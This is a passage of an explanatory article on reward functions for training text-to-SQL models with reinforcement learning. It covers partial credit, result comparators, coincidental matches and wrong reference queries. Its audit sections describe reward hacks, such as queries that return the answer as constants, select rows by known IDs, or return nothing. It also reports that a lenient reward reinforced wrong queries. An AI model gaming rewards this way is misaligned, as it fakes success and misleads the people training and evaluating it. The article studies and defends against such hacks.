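# Reward functions for tasks with partly right answers: the case of SQL generation

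## What is a partly right SQL answer, and how does a reward train on it?

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language of relational databases. A system receives the question and the database's schema (the list of its tables and columns) and writes a query, which the database runs to return a table of results. Early systems used hand-written rules and templates, but current ones use large language models. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) find in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* that many of the strongest systems since 2025 use reinforcement learning.

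Reinforcement learning needs a score, called the reward, for every answer the model tries. SQL seems well suited to this. Each question in a training dataset comes with a reference query, which the dataset gives as correct. A program can run this query and the model's predicted query, then compare the two result tables. The predicted query scores 1 if the tables are equal and 0 otherwise. This all-or-nothing test is called execution match, and the rule that decides what "equal" means is called the comparator.

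Wrong queries are wrong to very different degrees. One might run and return the right columns but miss two rows, while another refers to a table that does not exist. Both score 0 without partial credit, which would give the first query some reward.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. Its training and test sets use different databases, so a system has to handle unfamiliar schemas. The BIRD benchmark, introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), has 12,751 question–query pairs over fewer databases (95), but these are much larger and messier, totaling 33.4 GB. The best published result on BIRD's test set that Dave and colleagues found is 81.67 percent, compared with 92.96 percent for human experts, so even the best systems still produce many wrong queries to grade.

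### One question and seven queries

Consider a small shop database. Its customers table has six rows:

| id | name | city | segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lima | retail |
| 2 | Ben | Oslo | trade |
| 3 | Chen | Lima | retail |
| 4 | Dia | Rome | trade |
| 5 | Eli | Oslo | retail |
| 6 | Fay | Rome | trade |

A second table, orders, has one row per order, with the columns id, customer_id and year. In 2025, Ana placed two orders, and Ben, Chen and Dia placed one each. Eli and Fay each placed one order, in 2024.

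The question is: "What are the name and city of each customer who ordered in 2025?" The reference query is

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.name, c.city
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.year = 2025
```

The JOIN pairs every order with its customer, which produces Ana's row twice, and DISTINCT removes the repeat. The reference result therefore has four rows and two columns: Ana/Lima, Ben/Oslo, Chen/Lima, Dia/Rome. Here are seven queries a model might predict instead.

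| | Predicted query | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | `SELECT DISTINCT name, city FROM customers WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE year = 2025)` | The four correct rows |
| Q2 | `SELECT c.name, c.city FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year = 2025` | Five rows: the correct four, with Ana/Lima twice |
| Q3 | `SELECT DISTINCT c.name, c.city FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id` | Six rows: the correct four plus Eli/Oslo and Fay/Rome |
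| Q4 | `SELECT DISTINCT c.name FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year = 2025` | Four rows, names only |
| Q5 | `SELECT * FROM customers` | The whole customers table: six rows, four columns |
| Q6 | `SELECT DISTINCT c.name, c.city FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year = 2015` | The right two columns, no rows |
| Q7 | `SELECT DISTINCT c.name, c.town FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id WHERE o.year = 2025` | An error: there is no column "town" |

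Q1 is correct, although its wording differs a good deal from the reference query. Q3 to Q7 fail the execution match. Q2 fails if the comparator counts repeated rows. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual set-based comparison ignores repeats, so Q2 would pass under it.

### How a score changes the model

The older way to adapt a model to SQL is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference query token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). By that standard, Q1 is a poor match for the reference. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead writes its own queries, a program runs and scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Q1 then gets the same reward as the reference query would. The program also replaces a learned reward model, a second neural network that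 estimates how good an answer is. Papicchio and colleagues see this as an advantage because fixed rules are harder to exploit.

Most recent work on SQL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The earlier standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward with an expected reward, which it predicts using another network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same question. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group.

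For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the rollout receives this same number. Leaving aside some safeguards that limit the size of each step, the update to the model follows the sum

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

in which π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model gives to rollout oᵢ for question q, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise it. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

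Suppose one of eight rollouts is Q1 and the other seven are wrong. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, about 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that, for two-valued rewards, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, which is √7 here. An all-or-nothing reward can work because a rare correct rollout gets a large advantage.

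Now suppose that all eight queries are wrong. Each reward minus the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as *SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does. The advantage of every rollout is then exactly 0, and so is the sum above. The rewards therefore don't change the model, even if one of the eight queries was a single word away from being correct.

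### How often nothing happens

If the model solves a question with probability p and the rollouts are independent, all G of them get the same score with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

which is the quantity that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses. With groups of eight and a question that the model solves half the time, fewer than one group in a hundred is wasted. At a success rate of 10 percent the figure is 43 percent, at 5 percent it is 66, and at 1 percent it is 92. The break-even point, below which most groups carry no signal, lies at a success rate of about 8 percent. So the stall is worst on precisely the questions where the model has most to learn.

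This appears to be common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, where 58.77 percent of 16,882 training steps produced groups in which every rollout got the same reward. Those steps used more than 46 million generated tokens. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.8 percent late. These are mathematics problems, not SQL, and the count includes groups in which every rollout was right. The rise could mean that the model had learned to solve more questions on all eight attempts, and partial credit can't help with those groups because they contain no wrong answers to grade.

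The all-wrong groups may be the more damaging kind. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and found that performance tended to be lower when a larger share of problems had no correct rollout. This is weak evidence that all-wrong groups cause harm, because a worse model fails on more problems regardless of what made it worse.

One way to reduce the problem without changing the reward is to sample more. At a success rate of 5 percent, raising the group from 8 rollouts to 32 cuts the share of wasted groups from 66 to 19 percent, but requires generating four times as many answers. Another way is to discard the useless groups and draw new questions until the batch is full. Luo and colleagues do both. They use 32 rollouts per question in the first stage of training and draw up to ten extra batches to replace groups whose rewards are all the same.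 Before training, they also remove the questions that a baseline model solved in all ten tries. But discarding groups only moves the effort to other questions. With 32 rollouts, a question that the model solves once in a thousand attempts still yields an all-wrong group about 97 percent of the time, and when that group is discarded, the question contributes nothing to training.

Partial credit changes the scores inside the all-wrong group. The simplest version is a floor, a small fixed reward for any query that runs. Luo and colleagues pay 1 for a correct result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong rows, and 0 for one that crashes or exceeds 60 seconds. Take a group made up of Q3, Q3, Q4, Q4, Q5, Q6, Q7 and Q7. The execution match gives eight zeros. With the floor, six rollouts score 0.1 and the two copies of Q7 score 0; the mean is 0.075, the standard deviation 0.043, and the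 advantages are +0.58 for the queries that run and −1.73 for Q7. The model now learns to stop inventing columns. (A floor of 0.5 would have given the same advantages in this group, because the division by the spread cancels the scale.)

The model learns something from this, but only briefly. Training reinforces Q3, which lacks one condition, exactly as much as Q5, which ignores the question. Once the model stops writing queries like Q7, all eight rollouts score 0.1, the spread returns to zero, and training on that question stalls again. To provide a signal beyond this point, the reward has to distinguish among the queries that run.

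Dense rewards distinguish between wrong answers, whereas sparse rewards give credit only for full success. In *Reasoning-SQL*, Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025) argue for dense rewards because the execution match, a sparse reward, gives many candidates identical feedback even though they differ in how much of the logic they have right. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026) similarly objects that a result with some data missing gets no reward. Papicchio and colleagues add that the lack of feedback affects small models most, because they seldom write a perfect query early in training. A dense reward therefore provides a training signal where a sparse one provides none, but experiments are needed to show whether that signal leads to better SQL models.

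### Which wrong query should earn more?

Somebody now has to put Q2 to Q7 in order, and there is no neutral way to do it.

A judge could score each result by its worth to the person who asked. Li and colleagues call queries that fail to fetch the correct values "totally useless" to the user, however fast they run. By that standard, all six earn 0. A milder judge would see some value in Q4, which identifies the right four customers but leaves the user to look up their cities, and in Q2, at least for a reader who wants a mailing list and not a head count. Q3 is dangerous because it returns six plausible rows, and nothing in the table marks Eli and Fay as mistakes. Q7 returns an error message, which misleads nobody, so a careful reader might well prefer it to Q3.

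One could instead ask how far each query is from a correct one. Q2, Q3, Q4, Q6 and Q7 are then all near misses. Q2 lacks a keyword, Q3 lacks a condition, Q4 lacks a column, Q6 has a wrong number and Q7 has a wrong name. Q5 is further off because it has no join, no date condition and no choice of columns. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case much like Q6, in which a query joins the tables correctly but filters on the value 'Female' where the database stores 'F'. That query earns 0, the same as one the model has made up entirely.

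The two standards differ most over Q5 and Q6. Q5 returns 24 cells, including all eight in the reference result, while Q6 returns nothing. A score based on the overlap between the result tables will rank Q5 higher, but one that compares the text of the queries will rank Q6 higher. *Progress-SQL* (2026) makes a similar distinction among the rewards in use, separating execution-based rewards, some of which give credit for the share of matching columns and cells, from rewards that match the predicted query against the reference query.

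A question can have several correct queries. Yu and colleagues knew this when they built Spider, and they told their annotators to use one pattern wherever equivalent queries were possible. Their metrics already included a match on separate SQL components, but its purpose was to diagnose finished systems. Used as a training reward, closeness to the one reference query can give a correct query a low score. Q1, for example, is correct but shares little of the reference query's structure.

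For training, the second standard is more relevant. A program scores the rollouts and the trainer discards them without anyone reading them, so it hardly matters that Q6 would have disappointed a customer or that Q5 would have given her something to work with. A query is useful for training if making it more probable also makes the model more likely to reach a correct query on the next similar question. The model only has to change one number to correct Q6, but it has to write almost the whole query to correct Q5, and a high reward for Q5 does little to move the model toward doing that.

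## When does a query deserve full marks?

Queries that pass the execution match get full marks, and those that fail get at most partial credit, so errors in this test lead to wrong rewards. The comparator may treat two different tables as equal, or reject a table that differs only in its layout. The database may lack the rows that would reveal a mistake. The reference query may also be wrong, in which case queries that repeat its error can get full marks.

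### Comparing the two tables

BIRD's usual comparator turns each result into a set of rows and checks whether the two sets are equal. A set has no order or repeats, so Q1 and Q2 both pass. The cells within each row do keep their order, so if Q1 selected the city before the name, it would return Lima/Ana instead of Ana/Lima and fail.

The "refined" execution accuracy of Papicchio and colleagues corrects both errors. It first compares the number of rows, so Q2 fails (five rows against four). It then sorts the cells within each row, sorts the rows, and compares the tables position by position, so the reversed version of Q1 passes. The usual comparator gives higher scores than the refined one on BIRD, mostly because it misses errors with DISTINCT, and lower scores on the Spider variants, where it penalizes harmless changes of column order.

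Sorting the cells within each row is a crude way to ignore column order, because it allows a different order in every row. Suppose a question asks for the winner and the loser of each football match, and the model's query returns the home team and the away team. Both the correct query and the model's query return the same two names for each match, so the sorted tables are identical and the wrong query passes. The refined comparator also ignores row order, so a query that should rank five products by sales can pass even if it lists them in the wrong order.

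In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) propose a comparator called robust execution match, which avoids both problems. Row order counts only if the reference query contains ORDER BY. The algorithm pairs the columns of the two tables by name where the names agree and by content otherwise, and each pairing holds for the whole table. The football query therefore fails if any away team wins. This comparison takes more computation than sorting because the algorithm has to search for the best alignment of rows and columns. When row order doesn't matter and a table has more than four columns, it shortens the search by aligning rows using only the one or two columns with the most distinct values.

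The table shows how the three comparators treat Q1 and Q2. In the last column, the question asks for the customers in reverse alphabetical order, so the reference query ends in `ORDER BY c.name DESC`. Q1 returns the right rows but in alphabetical order, from Ana to Dia.

| Comparator | Q1 | Q2 | Q1 with the city first | Q1 when order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of rows (BIRD) | pass | pass | fail | pass |
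| Refined execution accuracy | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Robust execution match | pass | fail | pass | fail |

ORDER BY in the reference query is only a rough sign that the user cares about order, and some questions need their own scoring rule. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, give the example of a request for "any two papers" by an author. If the reference query returns two papers, a prediction that returns two others will be marked wrong. They rewrite the reference to return all the author's papers and accept any subset of the right size. For questions that ask for a ranking, they compare the result tables cell by cell in order. An annotator has to choose the rule because it depends on the wording of the question.

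The comparator also affects what the model learns. Chen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the comparator inside the reward. The model trained with BIRD's comparator scored 69.2 percent on BIRD's development set by that comparator and 63.7 percent by robust execution match, which is stricter. The model trained with robust execution match scored 69.6 and 66.7. Training with the stricter comparator therefore raised the robust execution match score by three points without lowering the score by BIRD's comparator. The model trained with BIRD's comparator had trouble with questions that need DISTINCT or ORDER BY, the two things that comparator doesn't detect. There seems to have been only one training run per comparator, so the 0.4-point difference means little, but the pattern of errors makes the three-point difference more credible.

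Stricter comparison doesn't help when the reference result is empty, because the refined comparator has no rows to compare. If the question asked about 2026 and nobody had ordered yet, Q6 would match the reference despite its wrong year, since both would return no rows. So would `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which doesn't use the data at all. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that sparse test data make such false matches more likely, because many different wrong queries then return nothing. Zhu and Choi treat an empty reference result as an error in the dataset and change the question's conditions until the result is no longer empty.

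### Right by coincidence

Even a perfect comparator checks results on only one database, so a wrong query can pass. Q2 fails because Ana ordered twice in 2025. If she had ordered once, Q2 would return the four correct rows and pass every test in the table above. Q3 would also pass if Eli and Fay had never ordered anything. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a real case like Q2, in which a query missing a necessary DISTINCT passed because the benchmark database contained no duplicates. Zhu and Choi describe a reference query that averages a customer's order totals and a predicted query that averages the prices of single items. Both returned the same result because each of the customer's orders contained one item.

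Zhu and Choi also measured how often this happens during training. They used VeriEQL, a program that searches for a database, up to a fixed size, on which two queries return different results. In a 300-step pilot run with Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, VeriEQL found such a database for between 28.8 and 38.4 percent of the queries that had earned the full reward. The share averaged 32.8 percent and did not fall as the model improved.

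Test suites give lower figures. Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein introduced them for Spider in 2020. To pass, a predicted query has to return the same results as the reference query on every database in a collection. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) regraded eight published Spider systems with test suites in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*. Between 8.1 and 14.9 percent of the answers that were correct on the original database failed on at least one other. The regrading also moved one system, Graphix, from fifth place to third. On BIRD, *SynSQL* (2026) reports a relative drop in accuracy of 6 to 9 percent when queries have to match on several synthesized databases.

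The gap between 33 percent and roughly 10 percent is partly due to the different methods. VeriEQL refutes a query if it finds one small database, however odd its contents, on which the query and the reference give different results, so some of the queries it refutes might never give a wrong answer in practice. A test suite contains a limited number of databases and misses any mistake that none of them reveals. It can also reject correct answers, and Rai and colleagues call their figures upper bounds because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries. The models and benchmarks differ too. Probably at least several percent of full rewards go to wrong queries, and possibly many more.

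Zhu and Choi use VeriEQL in the reward. A query that fails the execution match gets 0. One that passes gets 1 if VeriEQL confirms it or reaches no verdict, and 0.8 if VeriEQL refutes it. They justify the small deduction by noting that VeriEQL can time out and doesn't support every SQL operator. But those cases already count as "no verdict" and get the full 1, so the 0.8 goes to queries for which the tool has found a counterexample. In a group of four rollouts with rewards 0, 0, 0.8 and 1, the advantages are about −0.99, −0.99, +0.77 and +1.21, so training makes the refuted query more likely, only somewhat less strongly than the confirmed one. A mild penalty makes sense if many counterexamples are unrealistic, but it discourages refuted queries mainly in groups where most rollouts already pass.

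Asking a language model to imagine the counterexample is less reliable. In *The Stochastic Shift*, which studies queries containing AI operators, this method rejected about 32 percent of correct queries.

### Databases the model never sees

Rai and colleagues move the idea of the test suite into the training reward. Their model can explore the original database while it works on a question. A program then runs the final query on that database and on a few hidden copies with altered rows. Let C₀ be 1 if the predicted result equals the reference result on the original database and 0 otherwise, and let C₁ to C_K be the same for the K hidden copies. The usual reward is just C₀. The strict form multiplies all the results:

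R = C₀ × C₁ × … × C_K

A single failure makes the whole product 0. The mean form also requires a match on the original database, but then pays according to the share of copies on which the query matches:

R_mean = C₀ × (C₁ + … + C_K) / K

Suppose again that Ana ordered only once in 2025. In the first hidden copy, Ben has a second order that year. The correct answer is still the same four rows, but Q2 now returns Ben twice. The second copy adds a customer, Gus from Lima, who also ordered once in 2025, so the correct answer has five rows. A third kind of query doesn't read the tables and returns as constants the four names and cities, which the model could have seen while exploring.

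| Query | Original | Extra order for Ben | New customer Gus | Usual reward | Strict | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | match | match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | match | no match | match | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four rows as constants | match | match | no match | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Rai and colleagues edit copies of the database in two ways, because each catches mistakes that the other misses. Some edits leave the correct answer unchanged and add rows that expose a particular type of bug: a second order for an existing customer, a payment split into two instalments, a cancelled order, or an outdated record next to the current one. Others change the correct answer, for instance by adding new customers, to catch queries that hard-code the original answer. Averaging the reward over the copies gives partial credit, so such a query gets 0.5 when there is one copy of each kind.

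The edits follow the rules of the business, so each copy is still a database the shop could really have. The correct answer must also be certain on every copy. Rai and colleagues wrote each reference calculation a second time in pandas, a Python library for tables, and kept a question only if both versions agreed on every copy. They dropped questions whose answer was empty or a single zero, and shuffled the rows of a copy to find queries whose result depended on storage order. The extra runs add about a millisecond of processor time per rollout.

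All this was possible because a program generated their databases and questions. A trainer who uses BIRD has no second implementation of each reference query and no written list of the rules the data must satisfy.

### Auditing the reward before training

Before training anything, Rai and colleagues tested the reward on queries whose correctness they already knew. For 1,302 questions about synthetic retail databases, they collected 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 realistic buggy variants of the reference queries and 2,839 hacks, which are queries written to collect the reward without answering the question. In the main version of this audit, they took one random copy of each kind, without regard to the bugs in the collection.

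| Comparator and databases | Buggy variants paid in full | Hacks paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| Set of rows, original only | 37.5% | 54.1% |
| Multiset of rows, original only | 29.5% | 54.1% |
| Set of rows, with hidden copies | 27.2% | 1.9% |
| Multiset of rows, with hidden copies | 16.8% | 1.9% |

A multiset keeps count of repeated rows. None of these rewards rejected a correct query.

The multiset comparator and the hidden copies of the database catch different mistakes. On the original database, comparing results as multisets instead of sets helped with only one of the thirteen types of bug, the 203 variants that lack a necessary DISTINCT. The set comparator gave full marks to all of these, the multiset comparator to 28.6 percent, and the multiset comparator with hidden copies to 7.4 percent. The copies helped with most types of bug, to varying degrees. Of the variants that fail to subtract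 refunds, 54.5 percent passed on the original database and 37.7 percent still passed with the copies. For variants that count customers they should leave out, the rate stayed at 40 percent because the random copies never changed the relevant rows. Overall, the copies reduced the share of buggy variants that got full marks by 43 percent in relative terms, short of the 50 percent target that Rai and colleagues had set in advance.

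The collection of hacks contains 1,302 queries that return the answer as constants, 1,302 that return nothing, and 235 that select rows by ID numbers found in the original database. The usual reward gave the full reward to every query of the first and third kinds and to none of the second. The 54.1 percent is therefore the combined share of constant and ID queries in the collection, and doesn't measure how often a model would try them. With hidden copies, none of the constant queries earned the full reward. The remaining 1.9 percent is 54 of the 235 ID queries (23 percent), which still passed because the altered copy had kept the same IDs.

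The finding that no correct queries were rejected is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rai and colleagues kept a question only if every paraphrase of the reference query gave the same result as the reference on every database. Those paraphrases probably make up the collection of correct queries, in which case the selection guaranteed that none would be rejected. The finding shows that the paraphrases are consistent, but a model may write correct queries outside that collection, and those could still be rejected.

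Copies chosen with the buggy variants in view can catch many more bugs. When Rai and colleagues selected up to three copies per question this way, only 1.5 percent of the variants passed. They call this an optimistic bound, since nobody knows in advance which bugs a model will produce. A separate generator, written without the list of bug types, is a more useful check. It did almost as well as the blind copies, with 17.2 percent of bugs and 2.3 percent of hacks passing.

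A simpler alternative is a larger database. Increasing the number of customers from 50 to 500 cut the share of buggy variants that passed on the original data from 29.2 percent to 0.8 percent. A single database of 150 customers, the size of the original and two copies combined, let through 7.8 percent of the bugs, fewer than the copies did. But with a single database, every query with a hard-coded answer or ID earned the reward, because the model can read a large database as easily as a small one. A larger database also helps less when a question concerns a single city or year, because only the rows for that city or year can expose a mistake.

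An audit like this takes little effort and works for any reward, including one with partial credit. Rai and colleagues tried some partial-credit rewards on the same collection, and the buggy variants received 0.65 to 0.66 on average, compared with 0.30 under the usual reward. Partial credit is meant to raise the scores of partly right queries, but these averages show how much reward a query can receive while still being wrong.

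### Does the stricter reward train a better model?

Rai and colleagues then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 60 steps, once with the usual reward and once with the mean form, and repeated both runs with three random seeds. They counted a test answer as verified if it was correct on the original database and on four copies from the separate generator.

| | Usual reward | Mean form with hidden copies | Difference |
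|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 |
| Seed 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 |
| Seed 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 |

On average, the stricter reward produced the worse model, which scored slightly below the 9.4 percent reached before reinforcement learning. On Spider, the stricter reward did better, with 29.3 percent with hidden copies against 27.8 percent without, a gain of 1.6 points before rounding. One seed again contradicted the other two, and the model had already reached 29.1 percent before this stage of training. The 95 percent intervals, which account for variation between seeds, run from −13.7 to +7.3 points for the first comparison and from −3.2 to +6.4 for the second. Neither comparison establishes which reward is better, and a study with only one seed could have reported a clear win for either.

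Rai and colleagues suggest that the two rewards were too similar in practice. During training, 84 to 88 percent of rollouts passed on the original database, and only 5 to 8 percent of those passes were coincidental, so the rewards differed on about 5 to 7 percent of rollouts. Few groups in their logs had any training signal, which seems to be an even more basic problem. Of the 240 groups in one of the main runs, only 28 would have had unequal rewards, and therefore any advantages, under the mean form, and only 26 under the usual reward. Both runs were learning from a few dozen groups, which would partly explain why the seeds differ so much.

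A second experiment weakens this explanation a little. It used 36 difficult questions on which 89 percent of the model's passes were coincidental, so the rewards disagreed often. Under the usual reward, the share of rollouts that passed by coincidence grew from 58.8 to 72.9 percent, which is direct evidence that the reward reinforced wrong queries. The strict reward kept the share nearly flat, at 52.9 percent before training and 53.3 percent after. The test scores were 7.1 percent for the usual reward and 6.3 percent for the strict one. The experiment had only one run per reward and very few questions, and both models ended up worse than they started.

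None of these results came from hard-coded answers. Rai and colleagues read 48 of the model's wrong answers and found no hacks. They also planted a table of saved answers in the database and taught the model to look there. Training with the usual reward then cut the model's use of the table from 16.9 to 2.1 percent of test answers, because queries that didn't use it earned more on average. The largest improvement in the audit therefore concerns behavior that this model did not show. A stronger model, or one trained for longer on questions it can't otherwise solve, might behave differently.

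The training results come from one synthetic schema, one small model and 60 steps. The test is also lenient, since its copies catch only 54 of the 103 buggy variants that pass on the original test database. The experiments do not show whether hidden databases improve training on BIRD, or whether they would help a model that makes more coincidental matches.

### When the reference query is wrong

Rai and colleagues exclude wrong reference queries from their study, but these may be the largest problem in BIRD. Zhu and Choi had SQL experts check about 2,500 questions drawn at random from BIRD's training set. The reference query needed correction in 52.1 percent of cases, the question in 26.2 percent and the accompanying domain knowledge in 18.2 percent. At least one error appeared in 61.1 percent of the entries.

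Some of the errors are blatant. One question is about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query filters for more than 10. Others depend on how strictly one reads the question. When several movies tie for the most ratings, the original query returns one of them and the corrected query returns them all. A lenient reviewer might have left some of these cases alone, but Zhu and Choi accepted a corrected query only if it returned a different result from the original, so their corrections change which predictions earn a reward.

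*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examines test data and reports errors in 52.8 percent of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the development set, and in 62.8 percent of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with published reference queries. These counts include ambiguous questions and wrong domain knowledge. In a random sample of 100 development questions, 41 reference queries needed correction. Earlier audits had reported lower rates, such as 32 percent for Mini-Dev, but even these are too high to ignore. The two recent studies come from the same group at the University of Illinois, so they don't confirm each other independently.

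A wrong reference query can make the reward too low or too high. Jin and Zhu regraded 16 systems on the 100 questions after correcting them. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent. Part of this rise came from clearer questions, since the corrections also reworded some of them. But in 12 cases, correcting the reference query alone was enough for CHESS's answer to be marked right, and in five of those the annotator had forgotten a DISTINCT.

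Models also learn these mistakes. ReViSQL, Zhu and Choi's training method, applies reinforcement learning to their corrected data. It raised Kimi-K2.6's accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Training on the original BIRD data, which has 3.8 times as many questions, lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even though that run also used the VeriEQL check and a penalty for ignoring domain knowledge. In one comparison, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it.

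The same group helped to correct both the training data and these tests, so some of the gain could come from learning the group's conventions about ties and duplicates. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because another model, Qwen3-235B, also scored 11.8 and 14.0 points higher on two versions of Spider 2.0 when trained on the corrected data. Correcting the references helped considerably more than refining the reward. With the corrected data in place, the VeriEQL check and the domain-knowledge penalty together added another 2.8 and 3.8 points to Kimi-K2.6's scores on the Mini-Dev versions.

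Testing on hidden databases can make a wrong reference query more harmful. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal verification to find databases on which two queries differ, gives an example from BIRD that asks for a patient's date of birth. The reference query contains a faulty filter, part of which has no effect. On BIRD's own database, the reference and predicted queries return the same date, so the prediction passes. On another database they differ because the reference is wrong. A reward that included such a database would penalize the correct prediction, which the usual single-database reward would accept only because the two results happen to match.

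One fairly easy way to look for bad references is to check the questions that a strong model repeatedly fails. Chen and colleagues set aside 466 BIRD training questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 32 attempts, inspected them by hand, and corrected 384 annotation errors. If that is roughly one error per question, about four in five of these questions had a faulty annotation. Partial credit is supposed to help on questions where every rollout fails. Some of those questions are simply hard, especially for a small model. On others, the rollouts may fail because the reference is wrong, and rewarding a query for coming closer to that reference will teach the model the annotator's mistake.

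## How can the overlap between two result tables be scored?

Q3, Q4 and Q5 fail the execution match, but their results overlap with the reference result. A result-based score turns this overlap into a number between 0 and 1. It needs only the two tables, so it works even when a dataset has answers but no reference queries. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained models on questions about athletes and their medals using only the answers, although their dataset also contained the SQL.

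### Counting rows

Row precision is the share of predicted rows that also occur in the reference result. Row recall is the share of reference rows that also occur in the predicted result. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

row precision = matching rows / predicted rows

row recall = matching rows / reference rows

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Q3 returns two rows too many, so it has a precision of 4/6, a recall of 4/4 and an F1 of 0.80. A query that returned Ana, Ben and Chen but not Dia would have a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86.

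Q2 gets 1 on all three scores if repeats are ignored. If they count, only one of its two Ana/Lima rows can be matched to a row in the reference result, so the precision is 4/5 and the F1 is 0.89. The overlap score should treat repeats the same way as the comparator. Otherwise Q2 can fail the execution match and still have a perfect overlap. QATCH, a toolkit for evaluating text-to-SQL models, has a stricter row score called tuple constraint, which counts a row only if it appears equally often in both tables. Q2 gets 3/4 on this score. A query that returned every correct row twice would get 0, although its row F1 would be 0.67.

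Kulkarni and Srikumar give partial credit through the Relaxed Exact Match Score, which they define as the "normalized overlap" between the two answers. This definition doesn't specify the denominator. *GRIPS* (2026), which uses the same dataset, defines the score as the fraction of reference items that the prediction recovers. If each row is one item, this is row recall, and Q3 gets full partial credit because its two extra rows don't lower the score. Q3 is then distinguished from a correct query only by a separate bonus for exact answers, which is ten times as large as the partial credit. *No Universal Prompt* (2025) uses the same name for an F1 score over the words in the answer, which gives Q3 0.80. Q4 gets 0.67 with this F1 score and 0 with row recall, so two papers that report a Relaxed Exact Match Score may be measuring different things.

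None of these scores depends on row order. QATCH measures order separately, using Spearman's rank correlation on the rows that the two tables share. When the question asks for reverse alphabetical order, Q1 gets 0 because its rows are in exactly the opposite order. But a prediction that contains just one of the reference rows gets 1, since a single row can't be out of order.

### Which column goes with which?

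Q4 and Q5 have a row score of 0 because neither "Ana" nor "1/Ana/Lima/retail" is the same row as "Ana/Lima". To give these queries credit for finding the right customers, the program must first pair the predicted columns with the reference columns.

The program could pair columns by name and compare the rows on the shared columns only. Q4 would then match on all four names, and Q5 would have the same row scores as Q3. Where the names differ, robust execution match pairs columns by content, which works well when the two columns are equal. It is less reliable for wrong queries, whose columns usually differ from the reference, so the program needs a threshold for how much overlap makes two columns a pair.

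*Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz et al., 2026) offers a third way, which is to replace the SELECT clause of the predicted query with the one from the reference query and run the result. This turns Q4 into the reference query, so Q4's only mistake must have been the choice of columns. But a simple text replacement would fail on Q5, because the reference clause uses the abbreviation c for the customers table and Q5 never defines it.

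Sometimes the question doesn't determine which columns to return. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a request for a list of customers could reasonably return IDs, names or both. Their toolkit therefore accepts several reference queries for one question and reports the best score among them. It also has a looser version of the execution match that allows missing or extra columns. Using several references carries over easily to partial credit, but somebody has to write the additional queries.

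### Counting cells

Papicchio and colleagues avoid the pairing problem by ignoring columns. Their dense reward uses three QATCH scores. With T for the reference result and P for the predicted result, the definitions are:

cell precision = |cells in both T and P| / |cells in P|

cell recall = |cells in both T and P| / |cells in T|

tuple cardinality = min(|T| / |P|, |P| / |T|)

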